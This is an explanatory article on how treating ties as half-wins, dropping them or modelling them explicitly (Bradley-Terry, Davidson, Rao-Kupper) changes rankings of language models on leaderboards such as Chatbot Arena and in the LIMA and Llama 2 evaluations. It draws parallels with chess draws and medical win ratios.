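# How the counting of ties changes pairwise comparisons between aligned language models

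## What a tie is and how it can be counted

An aligned language model is trained to behave as people prefer, for example to be helpful and harmless. Developers and researchers often compare two such models by pairwise judgment, in which both models answer the same prompt and a judge picks the better answer. The judge can be a person, another language model or an automatic metric. Many evaluators also let the judge name no winner. That verdict is called a tie, and any other verdict is a decisive vote. On Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare models blind, ties make up between a fifth and two fifths of the verdicts. Turning verdicts into scores requires deciding how much a tie is worth, and that decision changes the gap between two models' scores and sometimes which model ranks higher.

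Pairwise judgment caught on because older tests missed much of what alignment training does. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that people strongly prefer chat models after this training, but scores on benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, barely differ before and after it. They proposed collecting preferences directly, through Chatbot Arena and through MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions with follow-ups.

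### How a judgment ends without a winner

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked for comparisons instead of grades because it is hard to hold a large crowd of strangers to one grading standard. A visitor who cannot choose after the first answers can keep chatting until one model pulls ahead. Visitors who remain unsure can vote "tie" or "both are bad", which the site records separately. The procedure is much the same when the judge is a language model. Its prompt contains the question and both answers, and asks for the better one or a tie.

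A tie may mean that the two answers are equally good or equally bad, or that they differ by less than the judge can notice. The statisticians Rao and Kupper built a model on that last possibility in 1967. According to *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024), they reasoned that a judge has a "threshold of sensory perception" and declares a tie whenever the difference falls below it. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) also attributes ties either to objects that do not differ or to a judge who cannot perceive the difference.

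A tie can also be recorded when a judge gives conflicting verdicts on the same pair of answers. Zheng and colleagues ran their language-model judge twice on each pair, reversing the order of the answers the second time, and counted conflicting verdicts as a tie. They did this to guard against position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it is shown.

Some ties involve no judgment of quality. *LaoBench* (2025), a benchmark for the Lao language, uses language models as judges and a program to parse their verdicts. If parsing fails, the program queries the judge once more, and if parsing fails again, it records a tie.

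The share of ties therefore depends on the judge and its instructions as well as on the models. To test how much the instructions matter, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, had three commercial language models judge pairs of answers, one with citations and one plain. In 100 pairs, both answers reached the same correct conclusion, but the cited one omitted or weakened a step in the evidence, and two human annotators both preferred the plain answer in 91 cases. In another 100 pairs, the difference was so slight that both annotators preferred the plain answer only once. The researchers then tightened the judges' instructions in five steps, from a simple request for a preference to a strict rubric that pushed the judges towards ties.

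As intended, the strict wording reduced wins for the worse, cited answers to zero, from as much as 50.5% under the simple request. It also produced ties between answers that really differed in quality, and for some judges this began well before the strictest step. The judges still picked the right answer at least 93% of the time when the other was plainly wrong, so an evaluator who checked only these easy cases would have missed the problem. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a tie can be correct, when the answers are equivalent; defensible, when people cannot choose either; or a loss of information, when people see a clear winner. The number of ties alone does not show which kind an evaluator has.

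### The Bradley-Terry model and the Elo scale

A common way to turn verdicts into ratings is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and makes the chance of a win depend on the two strengths alone:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

A competitor with strength 3 beats one with strength 1 three times in four. The strengths are unknown, so software looks for the values that make the recorded verdicts most probable. Clayton explains this procedure step by step in *How I Sped Up the ChatBot Arena Ratings Calculations*. With only two competitors, the fitted odds $p_i/p_j$ are the number of times $i$ beat $j$ divided by the number of times $j$ beat $i$.

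The Elo scale, named after the chess master and physicist Arpad Elo, expresses those odds as a difference in points:

$$R_i - R_j = 400 \, \log_{10} \frac{p_i}{p_j}$$

Equal strengths give a gap of 0, and ten-to-one odds give a gap of 400. A gap of 100 corresponds to a win chance of about 64%. Only the gaps matter, so an evaluator can raise or lower every rating by the same amount. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) report in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* that Chatbot Arena fixed Mixtral 8x7B at 1,114 points and placed the other models around it. The scale is separate from Elo's method of updating ratings after every game. Chatbot Arena first used that method, then switched to fitting the Bradley-Terry model because, as Clayton notes, Elo designed his system to follow players whose skill changes, and a language model's skill stays more or less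 constant.

Neither formula allows for a tie, because the probability that $i$ wins and the probability that $j$ wins add up to one.

### What evaluators do with ties

The half-win rule counts each tie as half a win and half a loss for both models, so a model's half-win score is its wins plus half its ties. *LaoBench* applies the rule to a set of challengers that all face the same baseline, adding 0.5 to each side for a tie. Evalica, a ranking library, uses the rule by default. The documentation for its *Bradley-Terry* function lists a weight of 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie.

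Chatbot Arena reached the same result indirectly. Huang and colleagues describe how it entered every decisive vote as two matches with the same outcome, and every tie as one win and one loss. Clayton explains that it did this because the standard software it used accepts only wins and losses, not halves. Doubling every row of the data leaves the best-fitting ratings unchanged and allows a tie to be split evenly. A win and a loss between the same two models are together most probable when the models are equally strong, so each tie pulls their ratings closer together.

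The second option is to drop ties and compute scores from decisive votes alone. MPI-SWS's *Model Rankings* page does this. Its tables of head-to-head win rates and of battles per pair both exclude ties, so readers cannot recover half-win scores from them. Dropping ties is equivalent to giving them a weight of zero in the weighted Bradley-Terry model that Huang and colleagues present.

Wainer (2022), in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, calls the half-win rule "spread" and dropping ties "forget", and also lists "add", which gives both sides a full win. Dropping ties would cause a problem in Wainer's data. Over 20 data sets, a decision tree never beat the algorithm LightGBM, lost to it 17 times and tied 3 times. Without the ties, the record is 0 to 17, and the best-fitting Elo gap is infinite. Under the half-win rule, the record is 1.5 to 18.5, a gap of about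 436 Elo points. Wainer used "spread" but rounded the halves up, which made the record 2 to 19.

A third option is an explicit tie model, which gives win, loss and tie each a probability. Ties are most likely in this model between competitors of similar strength, and a tie parameter sets how common they are. Evalica has a separate function that estimates this parameter and the strengths from the data. The evaluator no longer has to treat a tie as partly a win, but has to accept the model's assumption about how ties arise.

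Evaluators who publish plain percentages instead of fitting a rating model count ties in two other ways. Some report wins alone, so a tie counts the same as a loss. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), which compares AI research agents by their benchmark scores, rounds each score to three decimals and counts a tie as a win for neither side. The choice has little effect there, since only 4 of 168 pairs of agents tie on one benchmark and 6 of 189 on the other. Other evaluators report wins plus ties, the share of verdicts in which a model did at least as well as its opponent, so a tie counts the same as a win.

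### Two models compared only with each other

Suppose a judge compares two models many times, and the first wins 50% of the verdicts, loses 20% and ties 30%. The half-win rule gives each side 15 points of the ties, so the first model leads by 65 to 35. Those are odds of 1.86 to 1, or about 108 Elo points. Dropping the ties leaves 50 to 20, odds of 2.5 to 1, or about 159 points. The same votes thus produce a lead half as large again under one rule as under the other. (Wainer's "add" variant would give 80 to 50 and shrink the lead to about 82 points.)

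Medical statisticians also have to choose how to count ties. In some heart trials, they compare every treated patient with every control patient to see who fared better. The "win ratio" divides wins by losses and ignores ties, while the "win odds" counts each tie as half a win and half a loss. *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials* (Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra, 2023) describes a trial of a heart-valve repair with 11,348 wins, 7,643 losses and 11,634 ties, where the win ratio is 1.48 and the win odds 1.28. In a drug trial where about 71% of the pairs were ties, the win ratio was 1.17 and the win odds 1.05.

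Ajufo and colleagues say that ignoring ties overestimates the effect of a treatment, and they prefer the win odds in most cases. Their argument is good when a tie means that two patients did equally well, but weaker when it means that a judge missed a difference. Counting each tie as half a win gives a model the score it would get on average if a fair coin settled every tie, which suits answers of equal quality. Dropping ties gives the same win rate as making the judge pick a winner in every tied pair, if those picks split in the same proportion as the decisive ones.

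If a judge declares ties because it missed real differences, settling them by coin toss gives the weaker side too many wins. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) shows this with simulated observers who chose "no preference" whenever the difference between two items fell below a randomly varying threshold. The analysis split those answers equally between the two items, and over 10,000 runs the estimated differences came out smaller than the true ones. According to the guide, a model of how people use the "no preference" option could remove the error, but only if it is known how often they choose it when there is no difference to see. Whether to offer the option at all is still disputed.

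When two models have been compared only with each other, switching between the half-win rule and dropping ties can widen or narrow the gap between them but cannot change which one leads. Under the half-win rule, the first model leads when its wins plus half the ties exceed its losses plus half the ties. The ties cancel, so it leads when it has more wins than losses, which is also the condition when ties are dropped.

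### Two models compared through a third

The protection disappears once the models meet a shared opponent instead of each other. Take models A and B, each judged against the same baseline:

| | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins | 40% | 62% | |
| Losses | 20% | 34% | |
| Ties | 40% | 4% | |
| Half-win score | 60% | 64% | B |
| Share of decisive votes won | 66.7% | 64.6% | A |
| Wins alone | 40% | 62% | B |
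| Wins plus ties | 80% | 66% | A |

An evaluator can rank either model first from the same verdicts by choosing how to count ties. Under the half-win rule, A is about 70 Elo points above the baseline and B is about 100 above it. With ties excluded, A is about 120 points above the baseline and B about 104. The two reporting habits produce much wider gaps, with B ahead by 22 percentage points on wins alone and A ahead by 14 on wins plus ties.

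The reversal comes from the unequal tie rates. Write $w$ and $l$ for a model's shares of wins and losses against the baseline. The half-win score is then

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{w - l}{2}$$

and the share of decisive votes won is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{w - l}{2(w + l)}.$$

Dropping ties divides a model's margin of wins over losses by the share of its verdicts that were decisive. A's margin is 20 points and only 60% of its verdicts were decisive, so its margin rises to 33. B's margin is 28 points, but 96% of its verdicts were decisive, so its margin rises only to 29. With the same 20-point margin, A would overtake B only if ties made up more than about 31% of A's verdicts.

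Two models that tie with the baseline equally often keep the same order under both rules, because their margins are divided by the same number. A model that loses to the baseline more often than it wins also cannot pass one that wins more often than it loses, because the division never changes the sign of the margin. The order can change when two models both beat the baseline or both lose to it, and have similar margins but different tie rates.

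Ratings on a large leaderboard also depend on chains of comparisons, although there is no single baseline. The Bradley-Terry model fits all the strengths at once, so model A's rating reflects its results against every opponent and those opponents' results against everyone else. Even two models that have been compared directly can therefore switch order when the rule for counting ties changes.

Models with nearly equal ratings are the most likely to swap places when the rule for counting ties changes, and ratings at the top of a leaderboard can be very close. Huang and colleagues found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which model came first on Chatbot Arena. They chose those votes for maximum effect, whereas dropping ties does not, but a change in the counting rule could still reverse a lead that small.

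## Chess and the models that give a draw its own probability

Chess tournaments use the half-win rule. A win scores one point, a draw scores half a point for each player, and the totals decide the final order. Two centuries ago, players did something closer to dropping ties. They regarded a drawn game as inconclusive and replayed it, according to *Drawn Games and Tied Pools* (Edwards, 2025).

Neither counting a draw as half a win nor dropping it predicts how often two players will draw, but an explicit tie model does. Glenn and David published one in 1960, Rao and Kupper in 1967 and Davidson in 1970. All three tie models can describe the earlier example, in which the first language model wins 50% of the verdicts, loses 20% and ties 30%. It leads by 108 Elo points if ties count as half-wins and by 159 if they are dropped.

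### A threshold for noticing a difference

Glenn and David started from a judge who cannot notice small differences. *Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments* (1959), which sets out the same model, points out that a method without ties in effect assumes a judge who perceives every difference, however small. In the model, each item makes an impression on the judge that varies at random from one comparison to the next. The difference between two impressions follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on the true difference $S_i - S_j$. The judge prefers $i$ if the difference comes out above a threshold $\tau$, prefers $j$ if it comes out below $-\tau$, and otherwise declares a tie:

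$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \Phi(S_i - S_j - \tau)$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = \Phi(S_i - S_j + \tau) - \Phi(S_i - S_j - \tau)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$.

Wong (1960) explains the estimation in *A Comparison of Two Scaling Procedures in Paired-Comparison Experiments Involving Ties*. The analyst adds the ties to each side's wins and converts both totals into positions on the bell curve. In the example, the first model wins or ties in 80% of the verdicts, a position of 0.84, and the second wins or ties in 50%, a position of 0. The gap between the models is half the difference between these positions, and the threshold is half their sum, so both are 0.42. A judge who noticed every difference would prefer the first model about 66% of the time, a lead of about 118 Elo points.

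Wong tested the model on 16 experiments in which people compared coloured tiles or foods. In seven of them, under either of two calculation methods, the observed counts differed from the model's predictions by an amount that chance alone would produce less than 10% of the time. If the model were right, only one or two such misfits would be likely. A single threshold for all pairs did not describe these judges well, though the idea of a threshold is plausible.

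Rao and Kupper kept the threshold and replaced the bell curve with the slightly different curve behind the Bradley-Terry model. Hunter (2004) gives their formulas in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + \theta p_j}$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\theta^2 - 1)\, p_i p_j}{(p_i + \theta p_j)(p_j + \theta p_i)}$$

The tie parameter $\theta$ is at least 1. When it equals 1, there are no ties and the model becomes Bradley-Terry. The judge's threshold is the logarithm of $\theta$. In the example, $\theta$ is 2 and the strength ratio is 2, so the first language model wins $2/(2+2)$, or 50%, of comparisons and the second wins $1/(1+4)$, or 20%. A ratio of 2 is about 120 Elo points, close to the 118 from Glenn and David's version.

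The probability of a tie is the chance that $i$ wins, times the chance that $j$ wins, times $\theta^2 - 1$. Software fits the strengths by maximising the likelihood, which is the product of the probabilities of all the recorded verdicts. Each tie therefore enters the likelihood as two decisive votes, one won by each model, times a factor that does not depend on the strengths.

Wainer's "add" variant, which gives both sides a full win for every tie, counts in the same way, yet it produced a lead of only 82 points in this example. Rao and Kupper's lead is larger because a win in their model has to clear the threshold, which makes it evidence of a bigger difference. If $w$, $l$ and $t$ are the first model's shares of wins, losses and ties, and the two models have met only each other, the fitted ratio is

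$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = \sqrt{\frac{w}{l} \cdot \frac{w + t}{l + t}}.$$

The first fraction is the odds with ties dropped, and the second is the odds under "add". On the Elo scale the result is the average of the two, so 120 is halfway between 159 and 82.

The threshold also implies how the ties would have split if the judge had noticed every difference. With a strength ratio of 2, the first model would win 66.7% of all verdicts, which is its original 50% plus 16.7 of the 30 percentage points that were ties. The ties would thus split about 56 to 44. The half-win rule splits them 50 to 50, and dropping them has the same effect as splitting them 71 to 29. So even if every tie reflects a small difference that the judge missed, the half-win rule is closer to the truth than dropping ties in this example, though it understates the lead.

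### Davidson's model and the points table

Davidson did not model a threshold. He kept the Bradley-Terry odds between winning and losing and added a third term for ties:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j + \nu\sqrt{p_i p_j}}$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{p_i p_j}}{p_i + p_j + \nu\sqrt{p_i p_j}}$$

The tie parameter is $\nu$. Two competitors of equal strength tie with probability $\nu/(2+\nu)$, so $\nu = 1$ means that a third of their verdicts are ties. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019) note in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* that, among verdicts that are not ties, $i$ wins with probability $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$, exactly as in Bradley-Terry.

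In the example, the strength ratio is therefore 50 to 20, or 2.5, and the lead is 159 Elo points, the same as when ties are dropped. The fitted $\nu$ is about 0.95. Davidson's model and Rao and Kupper's both reproduce the 50%, 20% and 30% exactly, because each has two adjustable parameters and only two of the three shares are independent. No amount of data on this one pair could show which model is right. The 39-point difference between the two estimated leads comes entirely from the models' different assumptions about ties.

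With more than two competitors, Davidson's model stops behaving like the dropping of ties. The reason is visible in the likelihood. A win by $i$ contributes $p_i$ to the numerator. A tie contributes $\nu\sqrt{p_i p_j}$, which is $\nu$ times half a power of $p_i$ and half a power of $p_j$. Multiplying all the verdicts together gives

$$L = \frac{\nu^{T} \prod_i p_i^{\,s_i}}{\prod_{i<j} \left(p_i + p_j + \nu\sqrt{p_i p_j}\right)^{n_{ij}}}$$

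where $s_i$ is competitor $i$'s half-win score, $T$ is the total number of ties and $n_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ met $j$. The denominator depends on who met whom but not on who won. The results enter only through the half-win scores and the total number of ties, so the fitted strengths cannot depend on anything else. It makes no difference to them which competitors were involved in the ties, as long as the scores and the total stay the same.

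With two competitors, the scores and the number of ties are enough to recover the full record. A score of 65 to 35 with 30 ties can only mean 50 wins and 20 losses, which is how the model arrives at the ratio of wins to losses. With many competitors, the model has only one total for all the ties, so it cannot recover each pair's record.

At the best-fitting strengths, each player's expected score, counting a tie as half a win, equals its actual score, and the expected number of ties equals the actual number. In a balanced tournament, where every pair meets equally often, these strengths rank the players in the same order as the points table. Edwards reproduces Davidson's proof. Any two players in such a tournament face the same opponents, apart from each other. The proof gives each player an imaginary match against an equally strong opponent, worth exactly half the points, which makes the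 two schedules identical. The stronger player must then have the higher expected score, and therefore the higher actual score. Firth and colleagues note that this holds whatever the value of the tie parameter.

The Bradley-Terry model with ties as half-wins also follows the points table in a balanced tournament, so switching from it to Davidson's model there changes the gaps between ratings but not the order. Davidson pointed out that Rao and Kupper's model doesn't guarantee a ranking that matches the points table. Its denominators contain $p_i + \theta p_j$ once for every comparison that $i$ wins or ties against $j$, so they depend on the results as well as the schedule.

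### The same score with and without draws

David, who had devised the threshold model with Glenn, later questioned Davidson's starting point. When two players have met only each other, their draws have no effect on the gap that Davidson's model puts between them. Edwards illustrates the objection with two matches of 72 games, both of which finish 48 to 24 on points:

| | Match without draws | Match with draws |
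|---|---|---|
| Wins, losses and draws for the first player | 48, 24, 0 | 32, 8, 32 |
| Davidson strength ratio | 2 | 4 |
| Davidson lead in Elo points | 120 | 241 |
| Rao-Kupper lead in Elo points | 120 | 161 |
| Half-win lead in Elo points | 120 | 120 |

Edwards finds it undesirable that the same score should produce a gap twice as large, since a long run of draws normally suggests that two players are close in strength. If one player wins one game, loses none and draws four, the score is 3 to 2, but Davidson's model puts the players infinitely far apart. Dropping ties also put Wainer's decision tree infinitely far from its rival, because the tree never won.

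The ratio of 4 is defensible because it measures how often the first player wins for every loss, which was four to one in the second match. It is the right number for predicting who will win the next decisive game. The ratio of 2 measures how the points were divided, so it is the one to use for predicting the score of the next match. Readers can easily mistake one for the other when both appear as Elo points.

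Edwards first tried to repair the model by setting the strength ratio equal to the ratio of expected scores, with a tie counted as half a win, and keeping Davidson's assumption about how often ties occur. This fixed the problem for two players, but with three players the model's ranking could disagree with the points table. In one of Edwards's examples, each pair plays 100 games and the players finish with 136, 131 and 33 points. The first player beats the third in every game but scores only 36 points against the second. The repaired model ranks the second player above the first, although the first has more points.

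The remedy that Edwards settles on has two stages. The first stage estimates the strengths with $\nu$ fixed at 2, whatever the data suggest. At that value, Davidson's formula for a win becomes

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \left(\frac{\sqrt{p_i}}{\sqrt{p_i} + \sqrt{p_j}}\right)^2.$$

This is the chance of winning two Bradley-Terry contests in a row between players with strengths $\sqrt{p_i}$ and $\sqrt{p_j}$. A draw corresponds to winning one contest and losing the other. Edwards takes these square roots as the players' strengths, which are the same strengths the half-win rule gives. Chatbot Arena used the same construction when it doubled its data to split ties evenly. The second stage holds the strengths fixed and fits the tie parameter to the number of draws.

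In the three-player example, the remedy restores the order of the points table. It puts the first player 289 Elo points above the third, compared with 759 in Davidson's model. Part of the difference is a change of scale, since fixing $\nu$ at 2 in Davidson's own version would give a gap of 577, which is exactly twice the half-win figure apart from rounding. The rest comes from letting the frequency of draws influence the strengths.

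The remedy has drawbacks. The two stages maximise different likelihoods, as Edwards notes, so the final strengths and tie parameter are not the joint best fit to the results under any one model. Fixing $\nu$ at 2 also assumes, in the first stage, that equal players draw half their games. When draws are rarer than that, treating every game as two separate contests overstates the evidence it contains, so margins of error based on the first stage are too small. The strengths are also the same as those from the half-win rule, so they understate the gaps between players when ties hide real differences.

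The remedy also depends on accepting that two draws are worth the same as a win and a loss. Edwards argues that one win and four draws should count the same as three wins and two losses. That is easy to accept for five games but harder for 500, where one player would have 100 wins, 400 draws and no losses, and the other 300 wins and 200 losses. The half-win rule treats these records as equal, but whether they are depends on how much a loss matters to the person using the ratings.

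Estimating a tie parameter is still useful for predicting draws or filling in missing ones. Edwards applies it to a contest in Paris in 1821, in which Louis Charles de la Bourdonnais, John Cochrane and Alexandre Deschapelles played for a stake over 21 rounds. The players replayed any drawn games, and the surviving record gives only the winners of the rounds. De la Bourdonnais won 14, Deschapelles 6 and Cochrane 1. From nine other matches of the period, Edwards estimated a tie parameter of about 0.48, meaning that equal players drew about 19% of their games. On that basis, the contest would have included about 12 draws and about 60 decisive games.

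Edwards's calculated strengths put de la Bourdonnais about 298 Elo points above Cochrane when draws are left out. The lead falls to 238 when the estimated draws count as half-wins. The exact number of draws is unknown, but at the estimated rate of about one game in six, counting them cuts the lead by a fifth.

### One tie parameter or one for each pair

The earlier example of models A and B, which face the same baseline, shows what a shared tie parameter can do to a ranking. A ties 40% of its verdicts and B only 4%. Explicit tie models, fitted to the same results with an equal number of verdicts for each model, do not agree on which of the two comes first:

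| Method | A above baseline (Elo) | B above baseline (Elo) | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-win rule | 70 | 100 | B |
| Ties dropped | 120 | 104 | A |
| Davidson, one shared tie parameter | 91 | 130 | B |
| Davidson, one tie parameter per pair | 120 | 104 | A |
| Rao-Kupper, one shared tie parameter | 65 | 124 | B |
| Rao-Kupper, one tie parameter per pair | 85 | 100 | B |

With one shared tie parameter, the fit of Davidson's model depends only on the half-win scores and the total number of ties. A scores 60% and B scores 64% against the same opponent, so B must come out stronger. Ties make up 22% of all the verdicts, and nearly all of them involved A, but the model cannot represent that imbalance. In its formula, two pairs can differ in how often they tie only if they differ in how evenly matched they are. A and B are both moderately stronger than the baseline, so the fitted model predicts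 ties in about 22% of the verdicts for each, while the actual rates are 40% for A and 4% for B.

A separate tie parameter for each pair removes the mismatch. The model can fit the tie rates of 40% for A and 4% for B exactly, whatever the strengths are, so ties no longer give any information about strength. The estimated strengths depend only on the ratio of wins to losses, which is 2 to 1 for A and about 1.8 to 1 for B. For any number of competitors, if every pair has its own unrestricted tie parameter, Davidson's model gives exactly the strengths that an evaluator would get by dropping ties.

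Davidson's model can thus give either answer, depending on how many tie parameters the evaluator allows. Edwards found the same behaviour in a small chess example. One player beats a first opponent by three wins to two, and a second by one win with four draws, so both matches end 3 to 2 on points. Separate analyses give a strength ratio of 1.5 for the first match and an infinite ratio for the second. A joint analysis with a shared tie parameter gives the two opponents equal strength, half that of the player who beat them.

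Rao and Kupper's model ranks B first even with a separate tie parameter for each pair. In this model, a tie always pulls the two strengths towards each other because it counts as a win for both sides. A has many more ties than B, so its lead over the baseline shrinks from 120 to 85 points, while B's shrinks only from 104 to 100. Explicit tie models can therefore produce different rankings even with added tie parameters.

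Fit to the data helps somewhat in choosing between a shared tie parameter and separate ones. An evaluator with enough verdicts would notice that a shared parameter predicting 22% is clearly wrong when the real rates are 40% and 4%. But a difference in tie rates does not show what the ties mean. Using separate parameters in Davidson's model discards evidence if A ties often because its answers are as good as the baseline's, but makes sense if the judge merely has trouble comparing the two styles of answer.

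Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) explore compromises between one draw parameter for all chatbots and one for every pair in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*. Chess allows a simpler compromise because draw rates vary systematically.

### Stronger players draw more often

In Davidson's model, the chance of a draw depends on the ratio of the players' strengths and not on how strong they are, so it predicts that two equal beginners will draw as often as two equal grandmasters. Glickman (2025) tested this in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, using games from international events between 1995 and 2007. To leave out mismatches, Glickman kept only games between players rated within 200 points of each other. About 39% of the remaining 19,453 games were draws.

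Glickman then estimated how the odds of a draw changed with the players' average rating, allowing for the difference between their ratings and without assuming that the relationship had any fixed shape. Draws became more common as the average rating rose, most clearly among the highest-rated players. Glickman suggests that this is because stronger players make fewer mistakes and are better at neutralising each other's plans. White's advantage from moving first may also grow with strength, but the evidence for that was weaker.

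The result is a problem for any model with a single tie parameter, and Glickman responded by letting the parameter change with the players' average strength. Let $r_i$ be the logarithm of player $i$'s strength $p_i$. Leaving out the advantage of playing White, the probabilities of a win, a loss and a draw are then in the proportions

$$e^{r_i} \; : \; e^{r_j} \; : \; e^{\beta_0 + (1 + \beta_1)(r_i + r_j)/2}.$$

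When $\beta_1$ is zero, this is Davidson's model with $\nu = e^{\beta_0}$. When $\beta_1$ is positive, stronger pairs draw more often. The full model treats White's advantage similarly, with one number for its basic size and another for how much it changes with strength.

Glickman fitted the model to 24,888 games from the US Open chess tournaments of 2006 to 2019. These tournaments suit the purpose because their players vary widely in level. The organisers pair players with similar results so far, which tends to produce uneven games in the early rounds and closer ones later. Most players already had a rating from earlier tournaments, which Glickman used as a starting estimate of their strength.

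The full model fitted best of the six versions that Glickman compared using the deviance information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises complexity and on which lower scores are better. By the usual rule of thumb, a difference of more than two or three points favours the lower-scoring model. The full model scored 43,821. Holding the draw parameter constant raised the score by 731 points, and holding White's advantage constant as well raised it by 837. The full model also came first when Glickman ignored the players' earlier ratings, but the simplest version came second, ahead of several more flexible ones, so the scores are probably too rough to rank all six.

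The estimate of $\beta_1$ was 0.12, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.14, so the effect is real but moderate. With White's advantage set aside, the model gives two equal players a 24% chance of a draw if both are rated 1,500, about 28% at a rating of about 1,850, and about 33% at about 2,200. Glickman prints 49% for the players rated about 1,850, but the printed calculation mistakenly raises their strength only in the term for a draw and not in the terms for a win and a loss.

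Glickman's model also changes how much a draw counts. In Davidson's likelihood, each draw contributes both players' strengths raised to the power 1/2, so a draw counts as half a win. In Glickman's, the power is $(1 + \beta_1)/2$, or 0.56 with the fitted $\beta_1$. Without White's advantage and the earlier ratings, and with $\beta_1$ held at that value, the model ranks players in a balanced tournament by wins plus 0.56 times draws. A draw counts for slightly more than half a win because, in this model, drawing is a sign that both players are strong.

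The extra 0.06 could only reorder players who have nearly equal points but different numbers of draws. A player with 50 wins and no draws has the same score under the half-win rule as one with 40 wins and 20 draws, but trails that player by 50 to 51.2 under Glickman's weighting. The adjustment is also based on a pattern found in chess. For other competitors, the sign of $\beta_1$ has to be estimated from their own results, and a negative value would make a tie worth less than half a win.

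## Human votes reported as wins or ties in LIMA, Llama 2 and GDPval

Evaluators who ask people to compare two language models often publish plain percentages instead of fitting a rating model. In 2023, researchers compared LIMA, a model aligned with little training data, with five other models and combined wins and ties in their headline result. The same year, Meta compared Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT and reported wins and ties separately. OpenAI's GDPval, which began in 2025 and compares models' work with that of professionals, combined them in its headline result, as the LIMA study did.

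### LIMA's 43% against GPT-4

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning. They wanted to show that a model learns almost everything it knows before alignment, and that alignment mostly teaches it a style of answering. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of five other models on 300 prompts, 70 from Reddit and 230 from the researchers themselves.

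According to the abstract, LIMA's answers were "either equivalent or strictly preferred" to GPT-4's in 43% of cases. LIMA won 18% of the comparisons and tied 25%. GPT-4 won the other 57%, about three times as many as LIMA.

Those ties may include pairs of answers that the workers did not consider equivalent. The workers had to imagine that they owned a super-intelligent assistant and needed help with the question. They could then answer that A was significantly better, B was significantly better, or neither was. A worker who slightly preferred GPT-4's answer had good reason to choose "neither". The "significantly better" wording suits Rao and Kupper's threshold model, which implies that LIMA would have won about 29% of the comparisons if the workers had chosen a winner however small the difference. The half-win rule gives 30.5%, and dropping ties gives 24%.

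The table applies four rules to all five LIMA comparisons and to the ChatGPT comparison in *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). *Llama 2* reports the wins and ties, and the losses are the remainder. DaVinci003 was an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, and Alpaca was the same LLaMA model as LIMA but fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

| Comparison | Wins alone | Ties | Losses | Wins plus ties | Half-win score | Share of decisive votes won |
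|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA against GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 43% | 30.5% | 24.0% |
| LIMA against Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 46% | 35.0% | 30.8% |
| LIMA against Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 58% | 45.5% | 44.0% |
| LIMA against DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 65% | 54.5% | 55.7% |
| LIMA against Alpaca | 53% | 21% | 26% | 74% | 63.5% | 67.1% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B against ChatGPT | 36% | 31.5% | 32.5% | 67.5% | 51.8% | 52.6% |

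Readers who treat 50% as an even contest would judge three of the six pairs differently depending on how ties are counted. LIMA scores above 50% against Bard only on wins plus ties, although Bard won more often than LIMA did. LIMA scores below 50% against DaVinci003 on wins alone but above it on every other measure, and the same is true of Llama 2-Chat against ChatGPT. When two models are compared directly, the half-win score and the share of decisive votes must fall on the same side of 50%.

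If each of the 300 prompts supplied one verdict, sampling error also makes the half-win scores uncertain by about five points either way. Bard's lead over LIMA or LIMA's lead over DaVinci003 could be due to chance, however ties are counted.

LIMA trailed GPT-4 under all four rules for counting ties. Even when every tie counted in its favour, it stayed below 50%. That gap is far too large to justify The Decoder's headline, *Meta's new LIMA language model reaches GPT-4 level*.

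Zhou and colleagues also gave ties partial credit when they measured how well judges agreed. A pair of judges earned one point for the same verdict, half a point if only one of them voted for a tie, and nothing if they picked opposite winners. Crowd workers scored 82% against each other on 50 examples. Someone who always voted for a tie would score about 61% against a worker who did so about 23% of the time, the tie rate in the main study, so 82% is less impressive than it looks.

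### A different judge and a different tie option

Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparisons with GPT-4 as the judge, using the same instructions. The results were broadly similar, but they contain a small reversal of the kind that can happen when two models face a shared opponent. Here the shared opponent is LIMA:

| | GPT-4 | Claude | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins, ties and losses against LIMA | 66%, 15%, 19% | 63%, 23%, 14% | |
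| Wins alone | 66% | 63% | GPT-4 |
| Wins plus ties | 81% | 86% | Claude |
| Half-win score | 73.5% | 74.5% | Claude |
| Share of decisive votes won | 77.6% | 81.8% | Claude |

The half-win scores differ by only three prompts out of 300, which is no evidence that Claude was the better model. The human votes put GPT-4 first under every rule, but an evaluator with only the GPT-4 verdicts could have published either order, depending on how ties were counted.

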